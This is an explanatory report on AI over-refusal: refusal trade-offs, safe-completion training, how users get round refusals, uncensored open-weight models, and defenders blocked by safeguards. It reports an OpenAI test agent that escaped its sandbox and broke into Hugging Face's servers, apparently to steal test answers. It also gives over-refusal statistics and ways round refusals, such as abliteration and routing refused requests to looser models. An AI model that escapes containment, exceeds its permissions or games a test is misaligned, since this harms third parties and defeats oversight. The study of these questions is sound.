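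Real safeguards often show the same trade-off. Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match). The later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was much less likely to refuse harmless prompts, but it refused only 62% of harmful ones. One defence that Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined cut the success rate of jailbreaks against a Llama 3 model to 5.46%, but it also led the model to refuse 75.96% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones, which is a problem for people who defend computer systems.

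A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless prompts as the later GPT-3.5 Turbo but were much safer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of look-alikes. That is a good result, particularly on look-alikes, but if jailbreaks were rare, most of the requests it flagged would still be harmless.

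*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85% to reduce false positives. Fable 5 still wouldn't help with dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. We can't tell from the 85% alone whether Anthropic found a better way to recognise harmless questions or accepted more risk, because that depends on how many harmful requests now get through.

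### From all-or-nothing refusals to safe completions

A system that can only answer or refuse has no good response to a dual-use request, one whose answer serves both protective and harmful purposes, wherever the threshold for refusal is set. In August 2025, OpenAI described a different approach that it had used for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) proposed judging the content of the model's answer instead of the apparent intent of the request.

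In one example, researchers asked OpenAI's earlier model o3 for the electrical details of setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both a fireworks technician and someone building a bomb might need this information. o3 gave a full technical answer when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly. It had been trained to either comply or refuse, and this training made its response depend on the wording, even though the answer was equally dangerous both times.

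Under the older method, training rewards the model for correctly choosing whether to refuse. If the request counts as harmless, a complete answer earns the reward however dangerous its details are. In safe-completion training, one grader scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is

r = h × s.

In this example, which uses invented scores for the fireworks request, the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. A full technical answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.1. General safety guidance that suggests where to find the details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.6. The model learns to prefer the guidance because helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives and clearly explaining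 a refusal.

GPT-5 answered along these lines, withholding the figures, referring the user to fire safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offering to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Both a bomb-maker and a licensed technician would find this much less useful than o3's answer. With safe completion, the technician avoids a flat "no" but still has to find the numbers elsewhere. Under XSTest's rules, an answer like this to a harmless question would still count as a full refusal.

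### The measured effects of safe completions

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In a controlled experiment, they trained two otherwise matching models, one with each method. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the other model's on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

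That last gain is explained by the scale, which gives 1 to a flat refusal and 2 to a reply that offers only safety information. Replacing "I can't help with that" with a paragraph of advice therefore raises the score by one point. For people with harmless questions, who are the ones over-refusal hurts, the improvement was real but small.

The finished products differed more. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and they were also more helpful. But GPT-5 was a more capable model in other ways, so the training method can't be credited with all of the improvement. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. Among those it gave to 620 biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

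OpenAI also paid outside reviewers, who weren't shown its safety policy, to compare answers to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%, and the two equally helpful in the rest. These ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores because the reviewers weren't applying the rules that had shaped the training.

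Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested 20 models from several developers on 115 tasks. Each task had a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version, plus four rewordings of the dual-use one. A typical model answered all five dual-use wordings safely on only 53% of the tasks. On another 25%, it answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, but it still gave some unsafe answers, often to requests that it could identify as calling for restraint when asked separately.

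Vague answers were often unsafe too. When models discussed the risky topic in general terms, 58% of the answers were unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers, because even an overview can reveal a weak point. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it, 19% of the answers were unsafe. A language model graded the answers, and its harm scores for dual-use answers differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 3. People's own scores differed from each other by 0.56, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 58% and 19% is large.

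A general overview of thieves' methods may therefore be the wrong compromise for the shopkeeper worried about shoplifting. Specific advice on where to put the till, which shelves to keep in view and how to train the staff is less useful to a thief and probably more useful to the shopkeeper. A criminologist who wanted to know how the thefts are done would still have to ask again.

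## What people do after a refusal: a UK survey and a study of model choice

Someone who gets a refusal can give up, reword the request or take it to another chatbot. Tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench can't measure this, because they send prompts to a model without a real user involved. The evidence on what people do comes from surveys, recorded conversations and votes on pairs of answers.

### How many people try again

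*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a UK survey from June and July 2024. Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. They analysed longer questionnaires from 906 of these weekly users.

In the questionnaire, 834 people answered whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and 351 (42%) said yes, 186 of them once and 165 several times. Those 351 were then asked whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce what it had refused, and 231 of them, about two in three, said they had.

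Grosse and Ebert report the result both as "a fourth" of users and as 28%. Both figures refer to the same 231 people, who are 25% of all 906 participants and 28% of the 834 who answered the first question. The lower figure in effect counts the 72 who didn't answer as people who never tried. If the participants were typical of weekly users, roughly one in ten UK adults had done this by mid-2024.

Grosse and Ebert call all of these attempts jailbreaking, which they define broadly as trying to overcome a system's built-in limitations. This covers both someone who adds context to a question the chatbot misread and someone who wants help with a fraud. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene. Another was sure that the chatbot had misinterpreted a harmless request. The researchers wondered whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of these people better.

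Of the 231 people who tried, 129 said they wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information (they could give more than one reason). Women made up 26% of those who tried but 42% of the whole sample, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots tried more often. However, a statistical model that combined such traits could not predict who would try.

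These results depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Some of the refusals may also have been malfunctions, since 47 participants said they had noticed the refusal because of an error message.

### A smaller survey from 2026

The UK figures are more than two years old and predate GPT-5 and its safe completions. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent figure. In its anonymous online survey, which had 95 valid responses, 66.3% of respondents said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate.

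That is higher than the 42% in the UK, even though the question was narrower, but it doesn't show that refusals have become more common. With only 95 people, the sampling error is nearly 10 percentage points either way, and the two surveys drew on different groups. People in 2026 also had two more years to get at least one refusal. As Xu and colleagues point out, the figure is not a false positive rate. A person who got one bad refusal in a thousand requests counts the same as a person who got fifty.

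People also disagree about which requests are legitimate. The same survey described seven dual-use requests, explained the risks of answering and of refusing, and asked whether a model should respond. When someone wanted a list of common scams to work out whether their parents had fallen for one, 54% leaned towards a response and 14% towards a refusal. When a parent wanted the names of pornographic sites so they could block them, 73% leaned towards a refusal, which the parent would presumably consider wrong.

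### What users did in recorded conversations

Conversation logs don't rely on users' memories. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of chatbot conversations, recorded between 2023 and 2025, to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user carries on.

Simply comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who send risky requests often leave early whatever the model replies. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, and also adjusted statistically for the content of each request and for a moderation system's risk score. The quantity of interest is

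effect of refusal = share of refused users who sent another message − share of them who would have done so after an answer.

For one small model, Koala-13b, the adjustment reduced the gap between refused and other users from 21 percentage points to 3.

The main results cover 13 samples, each containing one model's conversations from one source. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to 13 and then 10 points in the next two versions studied. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points among general users but only 2.9 in a sample selected for risky requests, so the effect of a refusal depends partly on who receives it.

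The analysis included only requests with some sign of risk, and many of the users were enthusiasts trying out free research sites. The estimates also don't separate mistaken refusals from correct ones.

In these samples, the models refused about 22,200 opening requests, and users sent another message in the same conversation after only 3,046 of those refusals (about 14%). Excluding empty messages, Kireyev found that 58% of these follow-ups repeated or rephrased the request and 20% escalated to tactics typical of jailbreaks. So at most about 11% of refusals led to a renewed attempt in the same conversation.

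This is hard to reconcile with the UK survey, in which two in three people said they had tried again. The difference arises partly because the survey asked whether people had *ever* tried again, so someone who gave up nine times and persisted once counts as having tried. That can't fully explain it, because even if all 165 people who remembered several refusals had tried again, at least 66 of the 186 who remembered only one (35%) must have done so too. People may be more likely to forget a refusal if they didn't try again. The logs also miss anyone who started a new conversation or moved to another chatbot.

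After an ordinary answer, 6.5% of follow-ups were jailbreak attempts, compared with 20% after a refusal. Refusals may not have caused all of this difference, because Kireyev did not match the requests in this comparison, and models refuse the riskiest requests most often. The people behind those requests may have been more willing to use a jailbreak from the start.

### Which model people choose

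Users who leave may take their request elsewhere. On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads replies from two models and can vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026).

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for normal answers. (Users can also declare a tie, so the average is below half.) Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer to the same request. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current data, won 16% overall. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal.

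Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena data to study competition between providers. They estimated a discrete choice model, a standard economic method for inferring how much people value each option from the choices they make. It covers users' choice between making a safe or a risky request, and their choice between two language models' replies when either model might refuse.

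A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that an answer from a strong model is worth 2 points to a user, an answer from a weak model is worth 1, and a refusal is worth nothing. Each model's value is the worth of its answer multiplied by the chance that it answers. If those values are a for the strong model and b for the weak one, a common formula gives

strong model's share = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

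Both models always answer ordinary requests, so a = 2 and b = 1, and the strong model gets 73% of them. For risky requests, the shares depend on how often each model refuses:

| Policy on risky requests | Value of strong model | Value of weak model | Strong model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model refuses 70%, weak model 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Both refuse 70% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Both refuse 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 71% |

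In the invented example, the weak model wins most of the risky requests only because the strong one refuses them. Kireyev and Vitorino found the same pattern in the votes. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but they also refused more. Those refusals let the weaker open-source models compete for part of the market, which made it less concentrated. A rule requiring the same moderation policy for all models could therefore strengthen the leading companies. In the example, this happens whether the common policy is strict or lenient.

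The result is less encouraging for safety, because people with harmful requests can also turn to the lenient models. A strict provider may still prevent some harm, since those users then get help from a weaker model. A strict policy shared by all companies would keep users from getting around a refusal by switching companies. However, it would reduce competition somewhat, and it would do little about open-weight models that users have altered to rarely refuse.

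Voting for a model on LMArena is also much easier than buying one. Voters see both replies side by side for free, and don't have to find the lenient model, pay for it or move any work to it. In real life, these obstacles may keep many people with a provider that sometimes refuses. However, *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found substantial "multi-homing", meaning that users of the same app use a mix of models. Its data come from OpenRouter, a service that connects apps to many companies' models, and lean towards programming and role-playing with invented characters. People who already have several models at hand can try another one after a refusal with almost no effort or expense.

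### Does over-refusal cause jailbreaking?

The UK survey suggests that providers could prevent some jailbreaks by refusing fewer harmless requests, but it does not show that this would prevent most of them. Of the 231 people who tried to get round a refusal, 111 did not name information as a reason. They wanted to amuse themselves, explore the limits or both, and even a model that refused every harmful request and nothing else would still have limits to explore.

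People were playing with ChatGPT in this way from its first weeks. *Interrogating AI* (Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng, 2025) analysed 372 posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all written before an update on 9 January 2023 that made the chatbot considerably more restrictive. Just over half of the posts were about playful uses, and tricking the model was one of six types of play. This suggests that people didn't need the stricter rules to start playing, but it doesn't prove that play is independent of refusals, because the chatbot already refused some requests and Reddit attracts playful people.

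The motives people gave don't show whether a refusal was justified, though, so over-refusal could account for more than half of the attempts or only a small part of them. The participant with the gory scene may have ticked "entertainment", but would have had no reason to push back if the model had written the scene. Someone may also start exploring a chatbot's limits because it refused something silly. But the 120 people who wanted information include an unknown number whose requests any sensible model would refuse.

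The survey is further limited because it asked only people who had met a refusal about getting round one, so their answers can't be compared with those of people who had never met one. People who experiment often run into more refusals, which would produce a link between refusals and jailbreaks even if neither caused the other.

Providers could get better data by having independent reviewers judge whether each refused request was harmless or harmful, without seeing what the user did next. They could then count how many of the later attempts came from people with harmless requests. This would also help with false alarms, such as an automatic filter flagging a nurse as an attacker for rewording a question three times.

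That count still wouldn't show what the same people would have done if the model had answered. Researchers could find out by using Kireyev's method with a different outcome. They would take harmless requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and check whether users who were refused made more jailbreak attempts over the following month, on any subject, than users who got an answer. If they did, mistaken refusals would be leading people into a habit of attempting jailbreaks, as well as denying them an answer.

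A policy change offers another test. When Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, it could have compared jailbreak attempts in biology with attempts in a subject whose rules hadn't changed. Suppose attempts in biology fell from 50 to 20 per 10,000 users, while attempts in the other subject fell from 50 to 45. About 5 of the 30 would probably have disappeared anyway, so the looser rules removed about 25, half the original 50. Some of those 25 attempts might have come from people with harmful requests who no longer needed a jailbreak to get an answer, so reviewers would have to check the newly answered requests before attributing the whole drop to fewer mistaken refusals.

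## Models with their refusals removed and who uses them

A user whose chatbot keeps refusing can switch to an uncensored model, an open-weight model that someone has altered to rarely refuse. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 such models and to five ordinary open-weight ones. On average, the uncensored models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the ordinary models with 19.2%.

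### Counting models and applications

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) follows these models from the people who make them to the software that uses them. The researchers searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific makers had published. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. It identified 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 for each original.

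These copies make a model hard to withdraw. Three accounts produced 52% of them. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate.

Other counts differ because researchers define the models differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598, partly because it included models that never had refusals to remove. One of these models had about 20 million downloads. Sokhansanj found 8,608 model pages in September 2025, with 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than a single popular ordinary model had. Downloads overstate the number of users because a program that starts on a new cloud machine every day may download the same model 365 times a year.

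10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. An AI classifier labelled 411 of them (25%) explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It labelled the other 1,232 (75%) ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. None were labelled harmless, although 16% of all the applications were for processing documents. No person checked the labels, and the researchers did not measure how often the classifier was wrong.

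Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 229 GitHub applications, who judged only 14 of them malicious, about 6%. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. At that rate, 10a Labs would have found about 100 malicious applications instead of 411. The 10a Labs data is more recent, so the true share may have risen. But the data also came from a different search, and the two teams may have defined "malicious" differently.

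### Applications multiplied before the models did

Programmers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, with growth speeding up from mid-2025. The surge in models came later, so it can't have started the growth in applications. Makers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the removal of refusals caught on, and about 338 a month after that. 10a Labs links the growth in applications to Ollama, a program that downloads and starts a model with a single command.

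If that is right, ease of use matters as much for bypassing safeguards as it does for the safeguards themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novelist loses half an hour a month to refusals. If setting up an uncensored model takes ten hours, the novelist recovers that time after 20 months. If setup takes half an hour, the novelist recovers it after one. Easier setup therefore gives the novelist a much better reason to leave the chatbot, even if the chatbot is no stricter than before.

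Some of the evidence for this doesn't depend on dates. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied posts from March 2023 to January 2025 on a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members complained of a steep learning curve, and one called installation "a usability nightmare". In the 10a Labs data, 43% of applications mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% point to direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models that Ollama offers by default powers 499 applications, while another maker's models, which other people had repackaged about 1,800 times, power only 109. The first family may be better known, but the contrast suggests that publishing more copies is not enough to get programmers to use a model.

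The timing is weaker evidence. Ollama improved gradually, so there is no single date on which installation became easy. Sokhansanj found that the monthly number of new uncensored models grew most in the second half of 2024, so the applications of mid-2025 may have been a delayed response to that growth. Coding agents were also making it easier to write small applications of every kind.

Researchers could count the applications built on ordinary open-weight models over the same months. If those also grew about fivefold, the growth would have little to do with refusals. Researchers could also check whether use of particular uncensored models rose faster after Ollama added them than use of models it hadn't added. Easy installation probably helped, since few people build on a model they can't get running, but nobody has measured how much.

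### Reasons for using an uncensored model

Members of the Reddit forum called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic" and compared a restricted model to a dull knife. They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, and some defended the role-play as safer than conventional pornography. They valued open models in general because using them kept code and personal data away from companies, let them experiment cheaply and avoided updates that broke their work.

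Some people run a model at home for privacy, which doesn't require removing its refusals. One forum member used a language model in therapy and ran it locally to protect patients' privacy. An ordinary open-weight model would be enough for that, unless it refused to discuss what the patients had said.

It is hard to tell how common each reason is. The table lists the stated purposes of models and web services in Lin and colleagues' data, and of applications in the 10a Labs data. An item in the first two rows can have several purposes.

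| What the researchers counted | Adult role-play | Adult storytelling | Hacking or security | General uncensored use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,598 models | 30% | 20% | 4% | 44% |
| 52 web services | 71% | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| 1,643 GitHub applications | 5% | 1% | 16% | 37% |

The share for adult role-play ranges from 5% to 71%, depending on where the researchers looked. Lin and colleagues drew some of their web services from two directories of sexual chatbots, which raises the share among web services, whereas GitHub attracts programmers. All three rows count pieces of software, so an abandoned hobby project counts as much as a busy service. One erotic role-play service in the study had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month.

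Evidence about individual users is mostly anecdotal. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by NPR's Huo Jingnan, mentions people who generated pornography and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack. On a cybercrime forum, one user advised another, who wanted help with scam calls, to remove a model's refusals. The story also mentions legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of possible attacks. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models, so criminals use them, but we can't tell from this what share of users are criminals.

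Over-refusal accounts for some of the demand for these models. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models (12%) meant for professional subjects such as coding, medical advice and offensive security, where ordinary models are more likely to refuse. A doctor with a question about overdoses might need one of these because an ordinary model wrongly refused to answer. But a model built for attacking networks could appeal equally to a company testing its own defences and to a thief.

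### Uncensored models as a paid service

A customer of a hosted service doesn't need to install anything, because the model runs on the provider's computers. Such services were rare in 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. AllModels now sells access to several through a single connection, its *Abliterated Model Router* ("abliterated" is a common label for models with their refusals removed). Venice.ai, which 10a Labs describes, sells access to uncensored models alongside mainstream ones, including GPT and Claude. Its main uncensored model costs $0.20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input.

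Another seller is Abliteration, a startup founded in Palo Alto in 2025. It advertises AI that "doesn't say no", according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026). Its August 2026 model is an altered version of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model still refuses to produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026).

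Abliteration evidently expects to attract customers whose prompts other models have refused. The search keywords on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, include "openai refused prompt alternative" and "claude refused prompt alternative". The page targets businesses such as security testers, content moderation teams and defence contractors. Abliteration lets them set rules for their own use of the model and promises to retain no data by default.

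In October 2026 Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its unrestricted AI. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, called this the worst possible time, because researchers had just disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had already objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. But the people rushing to repair those websites could also use a model that doesn't refuse questions about security flaws.

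### What users lose besides refusals

An uncensored model may differ from the original in ways its user doesn't expect. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested ordinary and uncensored versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as stock market forecasters. Each model received the same briefings on 60 Warsaw-listed companies over 18 weeks and predicted five times per briefing whether the share would rise or fall, for a total of 5,400 forecasts per model. The ordinary models never refused, so removing refusals should have made no difference.

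Both uncensored models were more optimistic than the originals, predicting a rise more often. The difference was 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 9.7), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

None of the models could predict the market, but a user might have mistaken the optimism for skill. In weeks when the index of large companies rose, the uncensored Gemma gained 0.57% on those shares while the original lost 0.04%. In weeks when the index fell, the uncensored Gemma lost 0.61% while the original gained 0.05%.

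Each model also had to state one weakness in its own forecast. In these statements, words expressing uncertainty fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per hundred in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell very slightly in Gemma but rose by 0.11 in Qwen, so users can't correct for the change by always discounting an uncensored model's stated confidence a little.

This was one researcher's study of one task, and the same maker had altered both models, so other uncensored models may behave differently. Fafuła had to repeat the Gemma part of the experiment after finding that the altered model came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions. An ordinary user would probably not have noticed the fault. It is unknown whether the models would be as optimistic when asked about a contract or a medical symptom, where optimism could do more harm than in a simulated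 share portfolio.

Users who run a model themselves also lose the provider's monitoring. A company that hosts a chatbot can close an account that keeps asking for phishing emails, and can correct a dangerous fault for everyone at once. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer of an open-weight model has no such oversight. The therapist on the Reddit forum would count this as an advantage. But if someone in distress starts to plan an attack, no provider will notice, and the model may make things worse. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher quoted by WYSU, worries about uncensored models that cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb.

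### Do strict chatbots drive harmless users away?

Some harmless users leave because of refusals. The forum members gave this as a reason, and Abliteration's keywords suggest the company sees a market among such users. In the LMArena study, refusals by stronger models let weaker ones compete for risky requests, and Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 while responding to a breach. When harmless users leave, the provider loses customers without preventing any harm, and they may end up with a less reliable model.

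Much of the demand would probably exist even if refusals were more accurate. Many people want erotic role-play, which a hosted provider may deliberately exclude, and criminals want help that any responsible provider would refuse. Others object to companies setting the limits. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that became popular in November 2025, told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. More accurate refusals would not address that objection, because the same companies would still decide.

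The trend over time also counts against over-refusal as the main cause. Most of the newer models in the OR-Bench comparison refused far fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, yet people kept making more uncensored models. However, removing refusals became much easier over the same period, which could have hidden a fall in demand.

A service that sells both ordinary and uncensored models could help show why people choose the uncensored ones. With customers' permission, researchers could take 1,000 requests sent to an uncensored model and send them to an ordinary one. Suppose the ordinary model refused 400, and reviewers judged 250 of those harmless. Fixing over-refusal would then remove the need for an uncensored model in a quarter of cases. Customers must have had another reason to use the uncensored model for the 600 requests that the ordinary model answered, such as price or a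 habit that began with an earlier refusal.

Even if some demand is unavoidable, it may still be worth making uncensored models harder to get. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security expert Alan Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the models to everyone. Hugging Face forbids models designed for hacking and in October removed one advertised for cyberattacks, though similar models remained. Members of the Reddit forum feared that restrictions would create a black market and lead people to download models from less trustworthy places.

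Sokhansanj suggests giving users ordinary models that can adapt to their values, so that fewer of them feel they need an uncensored one. For example, a hosted chatbot could let adults write gory horror or erotica while still refusing to help with weapons. That might bring back some novelists, but it wouldn't help people who left because they didn't want a company to read what they write.

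## Security defenders mistaken for attackers: the Hugging Face breach and a student competition

Someone defending a computer system may need to ask an AI model what a piece of malware does or whether a flaw in their company's software is dangerous, and an attacker could ask the same question in the same words. Safeguards against hacking can therefore block the people trying to stop it. In July 2026 this happened to staff at Hugging Face, the website that hosts thousands of uncensored models, while they were investigating a break-in.

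### How Hugging Face investigated the breach

From 9 to 13 July, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The requests contained many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The company complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". On 27 July, it published a more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report,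 while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They used the ordinary version, not an uncensored one. The final count was about 17,600 actions, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to examine them all. Hugging Face said that with AI it did in hours what would usually take days.

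The agent had also scrambled much of what it sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen passwords and keys as the staff found after decoding the messages. GLM-5.2 did much of the decoding, and running it in-house also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

It is unclear how much harm the refusals did. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, wrote that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no estimate of the time lost, but it came out three days after the agent's last action and already described the analysis, so the delay can't have been longer than a few days. The refusals also didn't stop the company from noticing the break-in, which its AI-assisted monitoring had picked up.

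### What the breach implies for hosted models

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaint on to the providers. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who went further and saw "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". He has a commercial reason to recommend open models, because his business depends on them.

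The same incident is also an argument for safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacking models had "reduced cyber refusals" and were running without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. OpenAI had loosened the restrictions itself to measure what its models could do. Hugging Face had first supposed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Nobody can be sure that the usual safeguards would have prevented the attack, but a break-in by models with fewer refusals is a poor reason to argue that models should refuse less in general.

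The narrower complaint is stronger. The staff wanted help reading a record of an attack that had already happened, and a model can do that without helping anyone plan a new one. A provider might still want some limits, since decoding malicious code can give the user a working copy of it. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its access program for verified defenders.

### Keeping a second model ready

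Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. Four days after the disclosure, one of its employees published a guide to doing this, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026).

Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it could switch models at short notice. Cisco Talos thinks most organisations couldn't, partly because buying the necessary chips can take months. A company could instead rent computers from a provider that lets customers run any model they like. It could also keep a commercial model for everyday work and install software that automatically passes refused requests to a less restricted one. Cisco Talos's most speculative idea is a model that companies in the same industry pay for and govern together. For any of these options, Cisco Talos recommends that security teams start by measuring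 how often their current model refuses requests.

The automatic handover is a kind of circumvention, although the employer approves of it. It requires no effort from the defender, which makes it attractive during an incident. But the software can't distinguish a defender from a dishonest employee any better than the provider could. A company that installs it takes over deciding who may ask what, and should probably limit the second model to its security staff and log their requests.

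### 2,390 requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers many more requests than the Hugging Face case, which involved one company and an unusual attack. These were ordinary requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American event in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The students sent 2,390 requests for help to one of three models, and Campbell and colleagues counted 291 refusals (12.2%). They treated every refusal as a mistake because all the requests came from defenders in an authorised competition.

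Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The models refused more often when a request contained one of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". They also refused more often when students said they were authorised, for instance by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side).

| What the request contained | Refused with it | Refused without it |
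|---|---|---|
| An attack word | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement of authorization | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A statement of authorization, among requests with an attack word | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The models refused some of the most useful defensive work most often. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means changing its settings to make it harder to attack, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused none of the requests about analysing logs, yet Hugging Face couldn't get help with that task two years later, after newer models had been released. The students' questions about logs probably contained little that resembled an attack, whereas almost everything in Hugging Face's log did.

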